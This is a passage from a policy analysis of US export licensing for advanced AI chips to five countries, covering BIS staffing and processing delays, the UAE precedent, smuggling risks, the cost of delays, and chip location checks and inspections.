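| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | July 2026 |
| Budget | $235 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| License applications processed | About 30,500 | 2025 |
| Average processing time | 62 days | 2025 |
| Checks on buyers before shipment | 54 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Checks on goods after shipment | 1,786 | Fiscal 2025 |

The most worrying figure is the 54 checks BIS made before shipment, about one for every 565 applications. That total covers all types of goods and all countries. BIS could focus its checks on AI servers, but unless it does far more checks, it will decide most applications from documents alone.

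Kessler told Congress in July that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials abroad. BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the increase. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, Roll Call reported.

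Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the budget request on the grounds that more agents would help catch people who lie but would do little to shorten the wait for a license. The unit that handles licensing had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, just one more than in 2013, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Nearly a fifth of its staff have since left, including at least 15 licensing officers. The request would add 38 people to the unit, mainly engineers and technical experts to support enforcement.

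### How long will a license take?

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, when it handled 37,943 applications and denied 2% of them, according to Marine Link. In a letter criticizing the bureau's current leadership, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared the 38 days with 62 days in 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's annual report, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office.

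The 62-day average covers everything from firearms to machine tools and excludes pending applications. Chip licenses seem to take longer. Transport Topics cites a Semiconductor Industry Association figure of 76 days for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Japan and Canada in the first half of 2025.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports even longer waits, based on an early 2026 survey of 31 technology exporters. More than half said their reviews averaged over 180 days. Among the seven firms that did not list China as a main market, the median was 135 days. CSIS recruited the firms through industry associations, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Still, a buyer in the five countries should probably plan for a wait of two to five months.

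More staff may not reduce licensing delays. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. If applications do wait for top officials, each new license requirement will lengthen the delays no matter how many licensing officers BIS hires.

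### What happened in the Gulf

The United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so their experience suggests what the five countries might expect.

| Date | Decision | Approved volume |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The license requirement takes effect | |
| By January 2025 | Microsoft receives licenses for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
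| September 2025 | Microsoft receives further licenses | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia receive approval | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | BIS lifts the license requirement for approved companies in the UAE | No volume announced |

The Microsoft figures come from the company itself. They overstate the number of physical chips in the September licenses because those licenses covered GB300s, which are many times faster than A100s.

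Licensing gave the US government leverage over buyers. In December 2023, the Emirati company G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology. But the process was slow for local companies, even those with strong political backing. G42 waited two years for approval to buy chips in large numbers, while Microsoft was already installing them in the UAE.

The US later eased its chip export rules for the UAE. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the country from group D:4 to a group of close partners, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS kept a chip license requirement for the UAE but exempted companies it has approved. The only Emirati companies approved so far are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and their status expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS renews it, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable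 Export Control Status* explains. US companies including Microsoft, Google and Amazon can also bring in chips without individual licenses, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

Warren objected to G42's exemption because of reported concerns that technology could leak to China. No public evidence settles whether licensing prevented diversion from the Gulf.

The Gulf model would also be harder to copy in Southeast Asia. In the UAE, the US government could negotiate with one government and a few very large buyers. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centers, many run by private companies that BIS may know little about.

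### Will smugglers lie, or move?

The Supermicro indictment describes false documents and staged inspections, and people willing to do this would also be willing to lie on a license application. Bureaucracy Times makes the related objection that BIS has not shown how much diversion more licensing can stop compared with better enforcement of the controls it already had.

Some evidence suggests that BIS was not making full use of those controls. According to Warren's letter, BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026. She also cited reports that it had held back from adding more than 100 companies flagged as security risks.

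Lying to BIS is riskier than lying to a salesperson, and it leaves a document investigators can use years later. The license requirement should therefore stop careless smugglers and make smuggling harder for careful ones. It will do less against those who avoid applying, for example by using a newly founded US company to claim the exemption.

Smugglers can also send chips through a country that is not on the list. BIS evidently expects this, because it wrote the rule to let the Commerce Secretary add countries and threatened those that tolerate evasion. The Secretary could act quickly, but only after someone notices the new route. The 2025 draft on Malaysia and Thailand took 16 months to lead to a rule. A worldwide requirement like that of the AI Diffusion Rule would leave smugglers no unlisted country to use, but BIS would have to process many more applications.

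Smugglers who move to another country need a company that can plausibly order thousands of servers, and a large order from a country with few data centers would attract attention. The requirement may therefore hinder very large schemes more than small ones, which can fit into the ordinary trade of almost any country.

### What delay costs lawful buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that licensing delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness". In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms said they had lost business because of these delays. Analysts cited by CNA warned that tighter scrutiny could slow the growth of Malaysia's data centers.

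A rough calculation shows what a delay could cost. Suppose a data center in Johor orders 100 servers with 800 H200s for $30 million and can rent out every chip for $2.50 an hour:

- **76 days:** 800 × 24 × 76 × $2.50 = about $3.6 million in lost revenue, or 12% of the purchase price
- **135 days:** 800 × 24 × 135 × $2.50 = about $6.5 million, or 22%

These figures assume the building is ready and customers are waiting. A company that applies while its data center is still under construction might lose nothing. Uncertainty is harder to plan around than a known delay, because a bank cannot know whether the license will take two months or ten, or whether BIS will grant it.

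The administration replies that careful review takes time. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the days of rubber-stamping such decisions were over. BIS also points out that its average processing time is below the 90 days the law allows. That is a fair defense of the average, but it doesn't help a company whose application takes 180 days.

Companies also need advice on a complicated new rule. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) says the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while emphasizing enforcement. But BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, so not every kind of help has declined.

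### Will buyers turn to Huawei?

Jensen Huang has long argued that restricting Nvidia's sales helps Huawei. American exporters make a similar complaint about licensing for China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of firms with delayed licenses said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. But the survey covered many kinds of products sold in China, so it is weak evidence on whether a Malaysian company could find a substitute for an H200.

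Malaysia has already shown how sensitive a switch to Chinese chips would be. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Kessler answered in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Huawei has since planned large increases, which weakens this answer. For now, most buyers in the five countries would probably wait for an Nvidia license rather than rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, though a long series of license refusals could change that.

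### Selling to China while licensing partners

BIS may now approve H200s for a company in Shanghai while a Malaysian hospital waits for the same chip. When BIS announced the rule, Representative John Moolenaar said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. That is still true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The five-country license requirement can coexist with licensed chip sales to China, because the government can examine and limit those sales, while smuggling avoids any limit. The requirement also covers newer chips that China cannot buy legally. For the H200, though, stopping smugglers does less for security if Chinese companies can get large numbers of the chips with permission.

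### Checking where chips are

A location check could show whether chips are where their license records them as supposed to be. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have such a check within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

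One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message:

1. A trusted server, for example in Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time the reply took.

A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the reply takes. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers of Singapore, a range that includes Johor but not China. A reply from the nearest part of China, nearly 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least 19 milliseconds.

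Dummy servers could not pass this test because they would not have the secret keys. A smuggler could keep the chips offline, but their failure to respond would give BIS a reason to send an inspector. The method cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one in Johor.

In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. It opposes building remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check does not require a kill switch, but foreign buyers may not trust that there isn't one. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

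Congress does not appear to have passed the Chip Security Act. Roll Call reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, including some on advanced chips. Any that do not become law by January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### Inspections and agreements with governments

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 10% of a data center's chips were missing and an inspector asked to see 30 chosen at random from the license record, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The inspector must choose the chips and be able to confirm their identity, or the owner could show the same ones twice. Inspections would therefore complement licenses and location checks well, but 25 officials abroad cannot visit many data centers.

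Host governments could do some of this work. Singapore has offered to help with US checks, and Malaysia is considering a register of the chips in planned data centers. BIS says in its annual report that recent trade agreements require several countries to align with US export controls and cooperate on enforcement. This help would cost Washington less than hiring hundreds of agents, but it depends on governments that also want Chinese investment.

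The UAE's system suggests a useful compromise in which BIS would examine a company once and then let it receive chips without a separate license for each order. BIS could reserve this approval for local companies that accept inspections and location checks. Singapore's request for "trusted access" could lead to something similar. Such an approval would shorten the wait for reliable buyers and give licensing officers more time to review other buyers, but a company that deceived BIS once could then divert many shipments.

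Congress has also considered ways to speed up ordinary licensing. A House bill introduced in April 2026 would require BIS to decide applications within 90 days and report its processing times every quarter, according to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would set up technical advisory committees, according to Bennet's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (2026). Both bills will lapse on the same date as the others unless Congress passes them.

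### Decisions and comments since November 19

As of December 5, 2026, BIS is not publicly known to have granted or refused any license under the five-country requirement. That is not surprising after 16 days, and BIS normally keeps individual decisions confidential. Nvidia's halt on server shipments shows that some orders are on hold, but not how many are waiting for a license.

There are no known public comments on the rule yet either, but companies often wait until close to the deadline, which is in January.
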